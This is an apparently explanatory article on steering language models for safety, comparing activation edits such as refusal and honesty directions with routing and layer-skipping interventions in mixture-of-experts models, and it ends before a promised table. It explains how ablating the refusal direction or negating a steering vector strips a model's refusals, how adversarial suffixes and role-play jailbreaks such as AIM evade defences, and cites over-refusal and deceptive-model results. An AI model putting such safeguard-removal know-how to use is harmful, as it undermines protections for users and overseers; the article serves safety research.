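# Steering a model's internal pathways or its representations: which gives safer control?

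## How a language model carries content and decides what to compute

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. It splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words), computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, appends it and repeats the process. Developers train these models to refuse dangerous requests and answer truthfully, and they mostly judge the result by what the model writes. Between input and output, the model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, which pass through a fixed arrangement of components. Anyone with access to the model's internals can also use software to change the activations or the arrangement while the model runs.

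Some safety researchers edit the information in a model's activations. For instance, they find a direction that represents refusal and shift the activations along it. Others change which components process the information, how much each one contributes, or when the processing ends. Researchers disagree about which approach gives safer control, and some doubt that either will be reliable unless training has already made every route through the model safe.

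### One layer of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design introduced in 2017. A transformer keeps one vector (an ordered list of numbers) for each token and revises it layer by layer. The vector has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) called this vector the residual stream and described it as a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself. Each component multiplies the stream by a fixed matrix to get its input, then adds its output back. That output stays in the stream unless a later component cancels it.

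A layer has two parts, attention and a feed-forward network. If x is the stream as it enters the layer, then, leaving out a rescaling step that keeps the numbers in range:

x′ = x + Attention(x)

x″ = x′ + FeedForward(x′)

Attention is the part that moves information between tokens. It consists of many attention heads working side by side, and each head does two jobs. The first is to settle where to read. For the token at position i, the head computes a "query" vector from xᵢ and a "key" vector from each xⱼ up to and including that position. The dot product of query and key, divided by the square root of the head's dimension, gives a score for every pair. A function called softmax exponentiates the scores and divides by their total, which yields positive weights aᵢⱼ that sum to one. The second job is to carry something over. The head multiplies each xⱼ by two further learned matrices, W_V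 and W_O, and adds up the results in proportion to the weights:

head output at position i = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ · (xⱼ W_V W_O)

Suppose a request contains the word "explosive" and ends with "please". An attention head working at "please" might put nine-tenths of its weight on "explosive" and copy into the vector for "please" whatever W_V and W_O extract from the earlier word. Changing the attention weights makes the head copy from a different word, while changing the value matrices alters what it copies from the same word. Elhage and colleagues stressed that these two operations are separable, and interpretability researchers now speak of the QK circuit (query and key, where to read) and the OV circuit (output and value, what to move). *Legible-by-Construction* (2026) points out that attention patterns are easier to inspect because anyone can plot them, whereas the value vector is a dense list of numbers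 that need not correspond to anything a person could name.

The feed-forward network works on each token separately. It multiplies the stream by one matrix, applies a non-linear function to get neuron activations, and multiplies those by a second matrix. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains that, equivalently, each neuron has one vector that detects a pattern in the stream and another that it adds to the stream in proportion to how strongly the pattern is present.

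After the last layer, one more matrix turns the stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Each component only adds to the stream, so the final vector equals the original token embedding plus everything that the heads and feed-forward networks wrote. Researchers can therefore remove a term from this sum, which they call ablation, or add one. But removing a head in layer 5, for example, also changes the input to every later component, so the later terms change too, and sometimes they make up for the missing head (self-repair).

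### Mixture-of-experts layers

In each layer of a plain, or dense, transformer, every token passes through the same feed-forward network. A mixture-of-experts model has many such networks, called experts, in each layer and runs only a few of them for each token. *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (Ye, Yuan and Sharkey, 2026) reports that the ten leading models with a disclosed architecture in the ranking kept by the testing firm Artificial Analysis all used this design.

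A small function, the router, chooses the experts. Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering MoE LLMs via Expert (De)Activation*, write the procedure as follows. Let h be the token's stream vector as it enters the expert layer, and let W be a matrix with one row per expert. The router computes one score for each expert,

z = Wh

and softmax converts the scores into probabilities,

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

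The layer keeps the k experts with the highest probabilities (top-k selection), rescales those k probabilities so that they sum to one, and returns the weighted sum

output = Σ p̃ᵢ · Expertᵢ(h), over the k selected experts,

where p̃ᵢ is the rescaled probability. The other experts do not run at all. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B selects 4 of 128 experts in each layer, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B selects 8 of 128, and the older Mixtral-8x7B selects 2 of 8. Qwen3-30B-A3B thus uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters on any one token. Not every model follows the recipe to the letter: OLMoE, a fully open research model, skips the rescaling, so its selected weights sum to less than one.

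Each layer has its own router, so a token follows a path of experts through the model. Each choice along the path depends on one matrix multiplication. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) finds that, as a result, tokens with similar stream vectors get similar scores and so use similar experts. Tokens with quite different vectors may also get similar scores, because the differences can lie along directions that the router's matrix maps to zero.

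### Running fewer layers, or stopping sooner

Because a layer only adds to the stream, a token can bypass it and still reach the next layer with a usable vector, minus that layer's addition. This is layer skipping. Laitenberger, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025), in *What Layers When*, built a version in which a small gate scales the output o of each attention or feed-forward block before it joins the stream:

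h_next = h + o ⊙ g(h)

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and g(h) is a linear function of h squashed to lie between 0 and 1. The tokens with the lowest average gate values skip the block, and their vectors pass to the next one unchanged. *BUDDY* (2026) notes that other designs decide once for a whole prompt instead of token by token.

In its older sense, early exit means that computation stops at an intermediate layer and the model predicts the next token from the stream at that point, usually because the prediction already looks confident. *VALSE* (2026) distinguishes this from skipping by which layers each can keep. An exit at layer k keeps layers 1 to k, whereas skipping can keep any subset, including deep layers that come after a gap.

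The newer sense concerns reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. Each token still passes through all the layers, but the model stops writing the chain early. *Early Stopping for Large Reasoning Models via Confidence Dynamics* (Razaviyayn and Feizi, 2026) ends the chain based on how the model's confidence in its intermediate answers changes. *LYNX* (Akgül, Kalaycı and colleagues, 2025) trains a probe, a simple classifier that detects a property from the activations, and applies it whenever the model writes a word such as "hmm" or "wait". The terminology can be confusing because papers use it loosely. *River-LLM* (2026), for example, counts layer skipping itself as a kind of early exit.

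### Two kinds of intervention

A content intervention edits the information in a model's activations. The commonest one adds a steering vector. Researchers record activations at some layer for prompts that show a behaviour and for prompts that show its opposite, average each set, and subtract one average from the other. While the model runs they add the difference v to the stream:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this difference-based steering from methods that learn the vector by optimisation and methods that take it from a dictionary of features. The dictionary usually comes from a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites activations as sums of a few, ideally interpretable, directions. Content interventions can also remove a direction from an activation. If r is a direction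 of length one, then h′ = h − (h·r)r deletes the part of h that points along r. Deleting the refusal direction makes a model stop refusing. A probe edits nothing by itself, but engineers can use one to decide when to make an edit.

A pathway intervention changes which components run, how much they contribute, what they attend to, or when computation stops. Examples include head ablation, layer skipping, early exit in both senses, and raising the attention weights on chosen tokens, such as those of an instruction. *Attention is Case-Sensitive* (2026) distinguishes this last technique from methods that manipulate the content of hidden states.

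In mixture-of-experts models, the main pathway intervention is expert steering, which raises or lowers the router's scores for chosen experts. Fayyaz and colleagues choose the experts by comparing how often each one runs on paired inputs that show opposite behaviours. They set an expert's score just above the highest in the layer to switch it on, or just below the lowest to switch it off, so the other selected experts keep a real share of the output. Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026), in *What MoE Routing Controls*, instead add a constant to the target expert's score. At the strength they mostly used, this raised the expert's weight in the sum of expert outputs to about 0.96, compared with about 0.42 for a naturally top-ranked expert. It is therefore hard to change which expert runs without also changing how much it counts, and a result from one method need not carry over to the other.

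Ablation can fall on either side of this distinction, depending on what is removed. Ablating a head removes everything that head wrote, in any direction, while ablating a direction removes everything written along it, by any component. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how researchers use interpretability, draws a similar distinction in safety work between manipulating safety-critical components and steering latent representations. It groups sparse-autoencoder features with the components, but such a feature is a direction in the activations, so editing it is a content intervention by the definitions above. Some methods do both kinds of intervention at once. *MetaSteer* (2026), for example, adjusts the query, key, value and output matrices of attention together, which changes both where heads read and what they carry.

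### A router reads the same vector

The split between content and the choice of computation is useful but doesn't always hold, as a toy router shows. In this example, the stream vector is h = (2, 1, 0), and the layer runs whichever of two experts, A and B, has the higher score. The router's row for A is (1, 0, 0) and its row for B is (0, 1, 0), so A's score is the first entry of h and B's score is the second. Without steering, the scores are 2 and 1, so A runs.

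| Change | Vector the expert receives | Score of A | Score of B | Expert that runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 | A |
| Add 1.5 to B's score | (2, 1, 0) | 2 | 2.5 | B |
| Add (−1.5, 1.5, 0) to h | (0.5, 2.5, 0) | 0.5 | 2.5 | B |
| Add (0, 0, 1) to h | (2, 1, 1) | 2 | 1 | A |

Adding 1.5 to B's score is a pure pathway intervention because B replaces A but processes the same vector. Adding (0, 0, 1) to h is a pure content intervention because the same expert processes altered information. Adding (−1.5, 1.5, 0) to h is a content intervention by definition, but it also sends the token to a different expert. If the model's behaviour then changed, an observer who saw only the output could not tell whether the new information or the new expert caused the change.

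Real routers have the same structure. Ye and colleagues split the stream at each layer exactly into a part that the router's matrix can pick up and a remainder that it multiplies to zero. In the toy case the first two entries make up the visible part and the third is the blind part. A router with 128 rows can respond to at most 128 directions in a stream that may have thousands, so there is plenty of room for edits it cannot register, and one published steering method, RARE, confines its edits to that room. (Ye and colleagues reserve the word "content" for the blind part; a content intervention in the sense used above may touch either.)

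An edit that doesn't affect one layer's router may still affect the next layer's. Ye and colleagues trained probes on six mixture-of-experts models to predict which expert a token would go to. Probes on the part of the stream that affects the current layer's router predicted that layer's choice about 99% of the time, but the next layer's only about 35% of the time. Probes on the remaining part predicted the next layer's choice roughly 65 to 75% of the time. The researchers attribute this to experts turning the remaining part at one layer into the routing signal for the next. Prediction is weaker evidence than intervention, and they leave open whether the clean separation within a layer carries over to the model's behaviour.

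Pathway choices also change representations. Athmaram and colleagues argue that biasing router scores changes only which experts run, while each expert receives the same input, so any change in output must come from the choice of experts. Strictly, this holds only for the first layer they steer. The newly chosen expert's output then enters the residual stream and changes the input to every later head, router and expert. Other pathway decisions also depend on the stream. Attention scores are computed from it, Laitenberger and colleagues' gate is a function of h, and the stopping rule in *LYNX* is a probe on hidden states. The labels "pathway" and "representation" therefore identify where someone intervenes, but not how far the effects spread.

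### What "reliable" means

Ostermann and colleagues call an adaptation method reliable if its behaviour stays stable across repeated trials, varied inputs and changes in operating conditions. A safety control has to meet more requirements than this, because an intervention can be stable and still badly damage the model. Five measurements matter when assessing one.

One measure is the size of the effect on the target behaviour. For refusal, researchers usually report the attack success rate, the share of malicious requests that get past the model's defences. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) measures this rate with a second model, LlamaGuard-3-8B, as judge. Any large enough intervention will disturb a model, so the raw rate needs a comparison. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) compares its steering vectors with control vectors of equal length and with vectors computed from shuffled labels. Athmaram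 and colleagues compare each expert path with random experts that receive the same bias.

Steering also has to change the generated text, and shifting the model's internal probabilities does not guarantee that. When Athmaram and colleagues routed tokens along a path of experts associated with money, the probability of money words rose to 3.6 times its level under a random path. But the share of money words in the generated text stayed near 1%, no higher than under the random path. Multiple-choice tests can miss this gap because the model doesn't have to generate any text.

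The usual side effect of making a model more cautious is over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, such as a question about how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* measures over-refusal with 250 harmless but alarming-looking prompts from the XSTest test set, and counts refusals by matching stock phrases. This method takes little compute, but it will miss refusals worded differently.

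Lost capability lowers scores on ordinary benchmarks, such as MMLU (exam questions across many subjects) and GSM8K (school mathematics), and on measures of fluency. The size of the loss depends heavily on the steering method. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (Ding, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of building a steering vector. Averaging the differences between contrasting examples often left the general ability of Llama models almost unchanged, while two methods that use principal component analysis, which finds the main axis of variation in data, caused larger and more consistent drops.

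The hardest requirement is that control must hold up when inputs change or someone deliberately attacks the model. Ding and colleagues choose the steering strength once, on separate calibration data, and keep it fixed while they reword the prompt, add a role to play, translate the request or encode it in Base64. They reason that nobody running a real system will retune a vector for every new phrasing. On a hallucination test with Llama-2-7B-Chat, the averaging method raised the control score from 0.59 to 0.78, but adding a role-playing preamble lowered it to 0.67. Their benchmark covers only vectors added at a single layer, so it does not evaluate edits to routing or attention.

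Even when a steering effect holds up, it can weaken a related safeguard. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) steered models of up to 8 billion parameters to refuse fewer harmless requests. All five methods worked, and the models kept their general abilities and still refused most plainly harmful requests, so they would have passed the usual checks. But they had become substantially easier to jailbreak, meaning to trick into complying with harmful requests by using specially written prompts. This happened even when the researchers had designed the steering to preserve refusal of harmful requests.

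An attacker who has a model's weights does not need a jailbreak prompt. They can reverse the intervention h′ = h + αv by making α negative, so that a vector for refusal steers the model toward compliance instead.

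## The case for changing what the model represents

Content interventions are attractive mainly because their arithmetic is simple, which also makes a steering vector easy to reverse. An engineer can find the vector with a few dozen prompts, apply it with one addition, and turn it up, down or off by changing α. This depends on what researchers call the linear representation hypothesis, the observed tendency of models to represent high-level concepts, such as sentiment, language or truthfulness, as directions in their activations. If a concept has a direction r, the dot product h·r measures how strongly an activation h expresses it, and adding a multiple of r changes that strength.

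Ostermann and colleagues argue that steering deserves a place beside fine-tuning and prompting. Their argument requires only that approximately linear structure be common and stable enough for adding a vector to have predictable effects, even if the hypothesis doesn't hold everywhere. They compare fine-tuning to reshaping the landscape of possible behaviours, and steering to deflecting the model's path through it, which leaves the original landscape in place when the steering stops. They rate difference-based steering well on reliability, specificity, efficiency and reversibility. The evidence is mixed on how far it generalises and on whether engineers can combine several vectors.

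A content intervention can also be more precise than ablating a whole attention head, because it can change a stream vector of several thousand entries along one direction and leave everything perpendicular to it unchanged. The direction also comes with a rough label, because a person chose the contrasting prompts. Ostermann and colleagues warn against trusting the label too far, since being able to change a behaviour doesn't prove that anyone understands the reasoning behind it.

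### The refusal direction

The best-known evidence for this view is in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024). The researchers gave each model 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the residual stream at the chat-format tokens between the instruction and the answer. At each layer and token position, they subtracted the average harmless activation, ν, from the average harmful one, μ, to get a candidate vector v = μ − ν. They tested all the candidates on 64 more prompts and kept the one that best stopped refusal when removed and best caused refusal when added, with little other change to the model.

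To induce refusal, they added v, with α = 1, to every token's activation at the layer v came from. Since ν + v = μ, this moves the average harmless activation onto the average harmful one. To prevent refusal, they scaled v to length one, r = v/‖v‖, and subtracted each activation's component along r, giving h′ = h − (h·r)r. This leaves h′ with no component along r, since h′·r = h·r − (h·r)(r·r) and r·r = 1. They repeated the subtraction at every layer and token so that no later part of the model could reintroduce the direction.

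A two-dimensional example shows how addition and projection differ. Let μ = (4, 3) and ν = (1, −1). Then v = μ − ν = (3, 4), which has length 5, and r = v/5 = (0.6, 0.8). Addition shifts every activation by v, so a harmless activation (2, 0) becomes (5, 4). Projection removes an activation's component along r, so the amount subtracted depends on the activation. For a harmful activation h = (5, 5), h·r is 7, and subtracting 7r leaves (0.8, −0.6).

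Arditi and colleagues tested 13 chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3 families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Removing the direction sharply reduced refusal rates, and the models wrote unsafe answers. Adding it made them refuse harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga, with the explanation that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

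The researchers also made the removal permanent. They replaced each matrix W that writes to the residual stream with W − r(rᵀW), which can no longer write along r. This cost less than $5 of computing for a 70-billion-parameter model. On 159 harmful requests from the HarmBench test set, the edited Qwen models complied with 78 to 84%, compared with 7 to 10% before the edit. General ability hardly changed. Llama-3 70B's score fell from 79.9 to 79.8 on MMLU and from 91.2 to 90.8 on GSM8K. Only TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common falsehoods, fell consistently across models, by 2.3 points in Llama-3 70B.

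This is strong evidence that a single direction can control a behaviour, because the researchers both removed the behaviour and induced it. But the edited Llama-2 7B complied with 79.9% of the HarmBench requests when it had no system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) and only 22.6% with its default one, so something besides the direction was still producing refusals. Arditi and colleagues call their result an existence proof and leave open whether the direction represents refusal or something like harm or danger. The yoga answer also points to a practical problem with using the vector as a defence, because adding it pushes every request toward refusal, even harmless ones.

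### Truth and honesty directions

Kenneth Li and colleagues applied the same approach to truthfulness in 2023 with inference-time intervention. The method uses probes to find where in the model true and false answers look different, then shifts the outputs of selected attention heads toward the true side. The heads still run and read the same tokens, so this is a content intervention even though it targets particular components. According to Ostermann and colleagues, the method made models more truthful while preserving their scores on general benchmarks.

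Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, took this further with an honesty direction for Llama-3.3-70B. In each of their 50 training scenarios, the system prompt told the model that it had made a specific mistake in an earlier session, such as missing a security hole during a code review, and an affected user then asked about it. Two versions of the prompt differed only in a closing instruction to report truthfully or to deflect. A logistic regression on the resulting activations supplied a direction r and a boundary m between honest and dishonest values of ρ = h·r. The researchers then steered only the tokens on the dishonest side:

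h′ = h + (s − ρ)r if ρ < m, and h′ = h otherwise

Here s is a target value typical of honest answers. A second version reflects the activation across the boundary by adding 2α(m − ρ)r, so the activation barely changes for a token whose ρ is just below m.

The direction came from one narrow kind of lie, but it also worked in other settings. On MASK, a benchmark in which the prompt pressures a model to lie, the honesty score rose from 53.6% to 81.2% with the target version and 75.5% with the mirror version. In a social-deduction game where impostors win by deceiving their crewmates, steering only the impostors raised the crewmates' win rate from 49% to 95% with the target version and 80% with the mirror version. The most important result for safety came from a copy of the model that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on risky financial data. The direction from the original model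 raised that copy's honesty score from 46.2% to 79.4%. An engineer could therefore extract a vector from a trusted model and keep using it after later training had damaged the model, at least in a case like this one.

Leaving the honest tokens unchanged did not remove all the side effects. On Llama, ordinary prompts unrelated to honesty often fell near or below the boundary, so the target version altered them too, and the model lost general capability. The mirror version preserved capability better because its corrections shrink near the boundary.

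### Steering only when it is needed

Several refusal methods try to solve the yoga problem by making the intervention depend on the prompt. *ALTSTEER* (Kwon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) describes four, all meant to protect ordinary use of the model from the refusal vector. CAST (conditional activation steering) checks the prompt's activations against a learned condition and adds the vector only when they meet it. SafeSwitch makes a similar decision with a safety probe that monitors the model's internal states. AdaSteer varies the steering strength continuously, based on one direction for harmfulness and another for rejection, so harmless and harmful requests can be steered by different amounts. AlphaSteer needs no separate switch because its learned steering term depends on the activation itself. A null-space constraint requires that term to be close to zero for activations from benign prompts.

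These designs depend on the trigger, which can fail on unfamiliar material. Kwon and colleagues set up CAST on Llama-3.1 using CAST's own search procedure, which produced a threshold of 0.25 at layer 13. Many school and competition mathematics questions then set off the refusal steering. Latent Guard, which compares prompts with stored examples of harmful and harmless ones, instead let many harmful prompts through.

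Kwon and colleagues' own trigger computes the cosine similarity between the activation at the prompt's last token and the refusal vector at each layer, then averages over layers. Steering starts if the average is above zero. It separated mathematics from harmful requests more consistently than the other two triggers, although Kwon and colleagues ran the comparison themselves. Their trigger may also miss some attacks. Arditi and colleagues examined one adversarial suffix, a string of odd text that makes Qwen 1.8B comply with harmful requests, and found that it suppressed the refusal direction until the activations looked like those of harmless prompts. Such a suffix would presumably keep the trigger from firing on a harmful request.

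Once triggered, their method makes good use of the fact that vectors come in degrees. Plain refusal steering tends to produce a stock sentence and nothing more, so they computed a second vector from the difference between explained refusals and bare ones, and removed from it any component along the refusal vector. At step i of an answer of at most T tokens, the strengths are:

refusal strength = λ₁(1 − √(i/T))

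alternative strength = λ₂(1 + √(i/T))

The answer to a harmful request starts with a firm refusal and gradually shifts toward an explanation and a safer suggestion. Kwon and colleagues report that Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5 answered harmful requests more constructively and remained as useful on benign ones.

### Refusal has several components

Models refuse requests for many reasons. A request may be dangerous or incomplete, or it may presuppose that the model has a body. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, computed a difference-in-means direction for each of 11 such categories in three models of roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters. If refusal were a single direction, these 11 directions would be nearly identical. In Gemma-2-9B, their cosine similarities were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were close to perpendicular.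 The directions for safety refusals clustered together, apart from those for refusals over missing information or abilities.

But adding any of the 11 directions had almost the same effect. Joad and colleagues built a test set on which each unsteered model refused half of the prompts it should refuse and half of those it should answer. On Gemma, steering along any of the directions made the model refuse at least 92% of the prompts it should refuse and at least 93% of those it should answer. Overall accuracy stayed near 50%, so steering had swapped one kind of error for another. The results are similar partly because steering this strong pushes refusal rates close to their maximum, but they found the same trade-off at lower strengths. The directions did differ in how they made the model word its refusals. The direction from requests that treat the model as human made it stress that it isn't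 human, while the direction from incomplete requests made it curtly express confusion.

Removing directions showed larger differences. Without the safety direction, the models still refused roughly 30 to 50% of requests that were unanswerable for reasons other than safety. On a shared set of harmful prompts that the models had refused, removing the core safety direction reversed 2% of refusals in Gemma and 14% in Llama-3-8B. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories reversed 81% and 70%. This may help explain why Arditi and colleagues got such strong results from one vector. They used 128 harmful prompts drawn from four datasets, whereas Joad and colleagues used 32 per category, so the earlier vector probably averaged over more kinds of refusal.

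Analysis with sparse autoencoders suggested a reason for the pattern. A small core of features was active across the categories, and a longer tail appeared in only one or a few of them. This gives some support to steering, because the shared core makes a single vector useful, and a trigger can make its use selective by deciding when to apply it. But the trigger doesn't restore the distinctions between reasons for refusing that the vector removes, and Joad and colleagues conclude that such interventions are "not suitable as principled safety mechanisms".

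### Prompting as a rival

A simpler objection to steering is that engineers could just prompt the model. In January 2025 Wu and colleagues published AxBench, a benchmark that compares ways of controlling a model's output, and found that prompting outperformed steering. Among the steering methods, those based on sparse autoencoders did worse than difference-in-means. Another 2025 study, by Wang and colleagues, found that steering elicited honesty only weakly and that fine-tuning worked better.

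Herbster and colleagues blame much of this on poorly chosen training examples and layers. On MASK, their method cut the rate of dishonest answers by 60%, compared with 15% in Wang and colleagues' study. The gap is large, but the two studies did not test their methods under the same conditions. The result also doesn't overturn AxBench, because Herbster and colleagues' main experiments tested a different question, whether steering could overcome a malicious system prompt. In five-turn conversations, steering restored honesty to about the level that an honest system prompt produces.

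AxBench still favours prompting for a developer who controls the prompt and wants a certain tone or topic. Steering has a stronger case when someone hostile has written the prompt, or when the problem is in the model's weights.

### Can a harmful concept be removed cleanly?

The objections so far concern how well particular vectors work. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Concentration for Faithful Representation Intervention*, ask whether a suitable edit always exists. They call an intervention faithful if it locates the harmful concept itself, so that erasing the concept also protects against kinds of jailbreak the designers never saw. They argue that in linear settings one can erase a harmful concept without damaging benign uses, but that this is infeasible in the general non-linear case.

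Difference-in-means steering and linear erasure can both miss a concept that the model represents. Suppose a model's activations take four equally common values. Harmful requests produce (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and harmless ones produce (1, −1) or (−1, 1). Both classes average to (0, 0), so the difference-in-means vector is zero and there is nothing to add or project out. The concept is still fully present, because a request is harmful exactly when the two entries of its activation have the same sign, and any later layer that can compare signs can recover it. LEACE, a standard method for linear erasure, makes the class averages equal. They are already equal here, so it would change nothing.

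Deleting the first entry erases the concept, since the second is 1 or −1 equally often in both classes, but it also removes whatever benign information the first entry carried. Deleting the second entry instead loses whatever benign information that one carried. Keeping both preserves the concept, because the two together reveal harm even though neither does alone.

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives the general accounting for cases with a finite number of possible vectors. Let X be the original vector, A the concept and Z the edited vector. If Z carries no information about A, then the information it retains about X obeys

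I(Z; X) ≤ H(X | A)

where I is mutual information and H(X | A) is the uncertainty about X that remains once the concept is known. In the toy case X carries two bits and the concept accounts for one, so at most one bit can survive, and deleting either entry achieves that maximum. The bound is attainable whenever the classes have the same distribution up to a relabelling of their members.

This result is somewhat encouraging for erasure, because everything except the concept's own share of the information can survive. However, a bit count does not show which bits survive or in what form. The later layers of a language model rely on finding particular information along particular directions, and an edit could preserve every permitted bit in a form they cannot use. The result therefore weakens the pessimistic conclusion of Yang and colleagues without refuting it. How often real models resemble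 the toy case is an empirical question.

Yang and colleagues' remedy is to change the model before steering it. They rewrite its training data so that each answer begins with explicit reasoning, which identifies any potentially unsafe concept in the request and judges whether it is harmful before the model responds. The conference version of *Concept Concentration for Faithful Representation Intervention* (2026) says the aim is to separate harmful concepts from benign ones, making the boundary between them simple enough for ordinary linear erasure to work. Across several intervention methods and model architectures, this training substantially reduced the success of both familiar and unfamiliar jailbreaks and kept performance on mathematics and code strong. But having to retrain the model first removes part of the original appeal, which was that an engineer could steer the model with little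 effort and fully reverse the change.

The alternative is to leave the model unchanged and use a more flexible method to erase concepts from its activations. *MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) is based on the idea that natural activations occupy only a thin, curved region of the available space, and that edits do collateral damage when they push an activation out of it. The method trains a non-linear probe for the concept and finds the change to the activation that would most affect the probe's prediction. It keeps only the part of that change that lies along directions in which neighbouring natural activations vary, then takes a small step. It repeats this process, training a new probe every eight rounds because removing the most obvious trace of a concept can expose another.

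Avitan and colleagues tested this procedure in 119 text and vision settings, including activations from 13 language models. Adding it to earlier erasers consistently reduced how much of the concept a probe could recover. The strongest variant also gave the best results to date on non-linear erasure for a given amount of damage to other concepts. However, both results come from probes on the edited activations, and a low probe score does not establish that a running model would refuse a jailbreak.

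## The case for changing which computation runs

Improving a model's representations helps only if later layers act on them, which they don't always do. In *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), a probe on a 7-billion-parameter model ranked hazardous medical cases above benign ones 98.2% of the time, yet the model's written answers caught only 45.1% of the hazards. *SafeDepth* (2026) reports that a later decision to run or skip a layer can reverse a refusal, even after harmful intent is readable in the activations.

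If a model already represents a request as harmful but still complies, strengthening that representation may achieve little, because the model is failing to act on information it already has. A component that could have acted on it may not have run, or may have contributed too little to the output. The main argument for pathway interventions is therefore that engineers should intervene where the model selects its computation. Mixture-of-experts models are the natural place to try this, because their routers explicitly select experts for each token in every expert layer.

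### Routing choices are easy to record

Qwen3-30B-A3B runs 8 experts per token in each of its 48 layers, so 384 expert numbers describe a token's whole path. The model has to compute these numbers anyway, and Fayyaz and colleagues note that logging them adds virtually no overhead. An engineer who reroutes tokens can check exactly which experts ran with and without the change. An edited stream vector has no comparable list, and its individual entries rarely mean anything to a person.

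Router scores also carry information about safety. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Reading, Not Manipulating*, studied two mixture-of-experts models that accept images as well as text. Some test requests paired a harmless picture with a harmless question, which were dangerous only in combination. The researchers trained a logistic regression on every expert's score at the last token of the prompt to separate safe requests from unsafe ones. When this classifier flagged a request, the system returned a fixed refusal before the model generated anything. The overall error rate, which averages false refusals in one category of safe requests with harmful answers in four categories of unsafe ones, fell from 33.6% to 4.4% on Qwen3-VL and from 67.8% to 5.4% on Kimi-VL.

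False refusals rose from 3% to 5.5% on Qwen3-VL and to 12% on Kimi-VL. Kimi-VL also lost 6 points on MMMU, a general test of understanding images and text together. The classifier doesn't change the model's own computation, so Kimi-VL presumably lost those points on questions the classifier wrongly blocked.

This is good evidence for monitoring a model through its routers, but not for steering it through them. In the same tests, raising the scores of experts associated with safety reduced the error only slightly, to 32.1% and 67.25% at best. The experts chosen for steering also overlapped little with those that mattered most to the classifier, which used patterns spread across many experts and layers. The classifier is also much like an ordinary probe, because router scores are a linear function of the stream vector.

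### How SteerMoE chooses and moves experts

In February 2025, *Mixture of Tunable Experts* showed that suppressing or stimulating small groups of experts in DeepSeek-R1 could change its behaviour. Fayyaz and colleagues developed SteerMoE, which uses paired examples to find the experts to steer, and tested it on six models.

For safety, the pairs come from BeaverTails, a dataset of questions and answers with human labels for harm. Each harmful prompt appears twice, once with a stock refusal such as "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that" and once with the dataset's harmful answer. The researchers run both texts through the model and count which experts process the response tokens. They use prewritten responses because a safety-trained model seldom produces harmful ones, but they acknowledge that routing may differ when the model writes its own.

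For each expert, let A₁ be the number of refusal tokens it processes, out of N₁ in total, and let A₂ and N₂ be the same counts for the harmful answers. The expert's score is the difference between its two activation rates:

Δ = A₁/N₁ − A₂/N₂

An expert that processes 300 of 1,000 refusal tokens and 100 of 1,000 harmful ones gets a score of 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. When the aim is safety, experts with large positive scores are candidates for promotion, and those with large negative scores for suppression.

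Fayyaz and colleagues ranked experts by the difference in how often they run in two sets, rather than the ratio, because ratios exaggerate rare events. An expert that runs 50 times in one set and once in the other has a ratio of 50, but it may have little influence on the model. Their comparison of the two rankings supports this choice. On a test of faithfulness to documents, Qwen3 scored 81% without steering. Switching off the 500 experts ranked highest by difference raised the score to 97%, while using the log-odds ratio to rank them gave 82%.

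Activation rates cannot separate the decision to refuse from the words that express it. In Qwen3, the token "Sorry" activates 45 of the 50 experts most associated with safety, and some of these may specialize in apologetic phrasing.

While the steered model runs, the method converts each router's scores to log-probabilities, s. It then sets the score of an expert e to

s_e = max(s) + ε to activate it, or s_e = min(s) − ε to deactivate it,

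where ε is a small margin such as 0.01. After that, the layer works as usual. Suppose a layer has four experts and runs two, and the router gives them probabilities of 0.50 (A), 0.30 (B), 0.15 (C) and 0.05 (D).

| Change | Experts that run | Share of the output |
|---|---|---|
| None | A and B | 62.5% and 37.5% |
| Activate D | D and A | about 50% each |
| Deactivate A | B and C | 67% and 33% |

Activating D makes it the top expert at every token, including this one, where the router had ranked it last. Deactivating A is a weaker constraint because the router still chooses among the rest. Fayyaz and colleagues recommend deactivation for this reason, and they found that as the number of altered experts grows, activation damages fluency much sooner than deactivation. But their safety settings use only activation, of 5 to 20 experts in each model. For faithfulness they relied mostly on deactivation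 and switched off 500 of Qwen3's 6,144 experts.

### Where the safety gain comes from

The ICLR 2026 abstract of Fayyaz and colleagues' paper gives gains of up to 20 points for safety and 27 for faithfulness. The 20-point safety gain appears to come from one model on one jailbreak, AIM, which tells the model to play an "Always Intelligent Machiavellian" chatbot. The other three safety tests ask for harmful content directly. The table shows the percentage of responses that Llama-Guard-3-8B judged safe, before and after steering toward safety, for four of the six models.

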